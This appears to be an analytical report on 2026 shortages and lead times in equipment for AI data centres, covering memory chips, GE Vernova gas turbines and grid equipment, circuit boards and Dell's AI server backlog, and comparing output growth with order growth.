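The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Share prices can fall long before customers change their orders, and the first signs of a change in orders are modest. Pritchard's *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce sees a slowdown in purchases of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Buyers may have enough stock, may balk at the price or may be unable to find any chips, and only the first would mean that the shortage is easing.

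Turbine orders also seem to have slowed. GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews. Its total under contract grew by 33 gigawatts in the first half, and it probably shipped another 7 to 10, so it signed about 40 to 43 in those six months. That leaves only 9 to 12 for the third quarter, compared with 20 or more in each of the previous two. The estimate is rough, but it fits the headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. The slowdown may have little to do with the fall in shares, since it began before most of that fall. Orders may have slowed because buyers who can't get a turbine before 2031 have less reason to hurry.

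None of this amounts to a wave of cancellations. Quoted lead times would be a poor early warning of one, because in early 2023 distributors hesitated to shorten them for fear that customers would cancel.

### What suppliers did with the money

GE Vernova had added hundreds of manufacturing workers and machines by October 2025, according to Utility Dive. Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog* reports that its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in September 2026 that it was speeding up its additions to turbine capacity by 50% this year. Even so, the published plan of 30 gigawatts in 2030 means growth of only about 11% a year from 2026, or a doubling time of nearly seven years. ServerNews reports that the average price per kilowatt in 2026 will be almost 50% higher than in 2025, which gives the company a strong incentive to sell more.

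The company could afford to grow faster. In October it doubled its share buyback programme to $20 billion, more than twice the reported $9 billion it agreed to pay for Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage grid equipment. Its suppliers may be unable to expand any faster, since Gallino names the few European forges that make turbine shafts as a bottleneck. Or the company may doubt that demand will last beyond 2031. Outsiders can't tell which matters more. The difference is important for AI planning because better coordination could help a forge expand in step with its customers, but it couldn't remove doubts about demand in the 2030s.

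GE Vernova also paid $5.3 billion for full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec GE. The purchase gives it more control over scarce parts but does not by itself increase transformer production.

Some electronics suppliers have moved faster. The laminate supplier with orders through 2030 plans to triple its capacity by 2028, which would mean multiplying it by about 1.7 each year if the expansion takes two years. Artillery shell output grew at the same rate after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Companies have put at least $10 billion into new board plants in Southeast Asia over three years, and at least as much in China. Glass makers are expanding more slowly, and Confidee's board member did not expect more glass fabric capacity before late 2027. The market research firm Yole forecasts that sales of boards with 18 or more layers will grow 15.7% a year until 2031, a rate at which sales double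 in almost five years.

*Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) reports that long contracts have spread through the memory industry as the shortage has deepened. In theory, these contracts should encourage suppliers to build by protecting them from another glut like the one of 2023. *Micron's massive profits are a guarantee of trouble* (Bryant, 2026) argues that today's extraordinary profits are a warning sign, and memory makers have good reason to remember how the last boom ended.

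So far there is better evidence that contracts move a buyer up the queue than that they create capacity. Computer makers with long-term contracts should cope best, while smaller brands without them face higher prices. Purism, a small American maker of phones and laptops, has resorted to buying memory on eBay, in lots as small as five chips. New firms may fare worst, since a distributor that turns away new customers is in effect rationing by past purchases. In September Amazon bought a $48 million stake in Gold Circuit Electronics, a Taiwanese circuit-board maker. That is tiny compared with the cost of new plants, so the stake is more likely to have given Amazon influence over deliveries than to have paid for extra capacity.

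### What planning has saved

Dell gives the most specific estimate of how much time early planning saves. David Schmoock, who runs the company's global revenue operations, says projects may take 60, 90 or 120 days longer when customers bring Dell in late, according to EconoTimes' *Dell Urges Earlier AI Planning as Component Shortages Strain Timelines* (2026). That delay equals between a sixth and a third of a 12-month wait for equipment.

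Some of that saving comes from taking delivery slots that other customers could have had. Schmoock's example is high-frequency trading firms that reserved delivery dates early. Dell benefits when customers order early, but the more productive part of its approach is sharing forecasts with its largest customers, which gives both sides longer to line up parts.

GE Vernova is investing in AI to automate its business processes and expects higher profit as a result, according to ServerNews. In these reports, neither GE Vernova nor Dell credits AI with shortening a customer's wait. AI may still have contributed, because firms have little reason to mention scheduling software in their quarterly results. In an overloaded plant, better scheduling would appear mainly as extra output. GE Vernova's results don't separate output gained through better methods from output gained by hiring people and buying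 machines, so an outsider can't measure AI's share.

### Output against waiting

Lead times can lengthen even when suppliers expand output quickly, if demand grows faster. The table compares growth in output with growth in orders. The order figures aren't strictly comparable, because three measure unfilled orders and the one for circuit boards measures new bookings.

| Product | Growth in output | Growth in orders |
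|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines, GE Vernova | planned: 20% from 2026 to 2028 | 111% in the year to June 2026 |
| Grid equipment, GE Vernova | 51% in a year | 60% in a year |
| Circuit boards | 13% in a year | 56% in a year |
| AI servers, Dell | about 100% in a year | about 88% in one quarter |

Grid equipment had the best result. Its order book grew by 60% in a year, but the time needed to clear it grew by only about 6%, to 2.7 years, because revenue grew by 51%. At the previous year's revenue, the present order book would take more than four years to clear. Some of the revenue growth came from higher prices and the purchase of Prolec, so physical output must have grown by less than 51%.

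Turbine suppliers have not responded on anything like that scale. To keep a new customer's wait at its mid-2025 length, GE Vernova would now need to make about 42 gigawatts a year, more than twice its output. Its planned expansion shortens the June 2026 queue by a little over a year compared with staying at 20 gigawatts a year. Electricity supply is also falling behind in the area served by PJM, the largest American grid operator, where data centres are adding five to seven gigawatts of demand a year while only two to three gigawatts of new generation come online, according to Gallino.

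In the quarter to the end of July 2026, Dell delivered $16.4 billion of AI servers, twice as much as a year earlier, mostly because it sold more units. It also booked $60.9 billion of new orders, bringing its backlog to $95 billion. That is 17 months of work at the current rate, but only about 11 months if deliveries keep doubling every year. Dell therefore doubled its deliveries of a complicated product in a year without a war, but its backlog still grew.

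Part of that growth relied on capacity diverted from other electronics. PC makers worldwide shipped about 16 million fewer PCs in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, and Dell's PC shipments fell by a quarter. Weak demand and high prices explain some of the decline, but AI servers also used memory and board capacity that would have gone to PCs. Turbine makers have no comparable product to cut back, so most of their growth has to come from new machines, new workers and larger forges.
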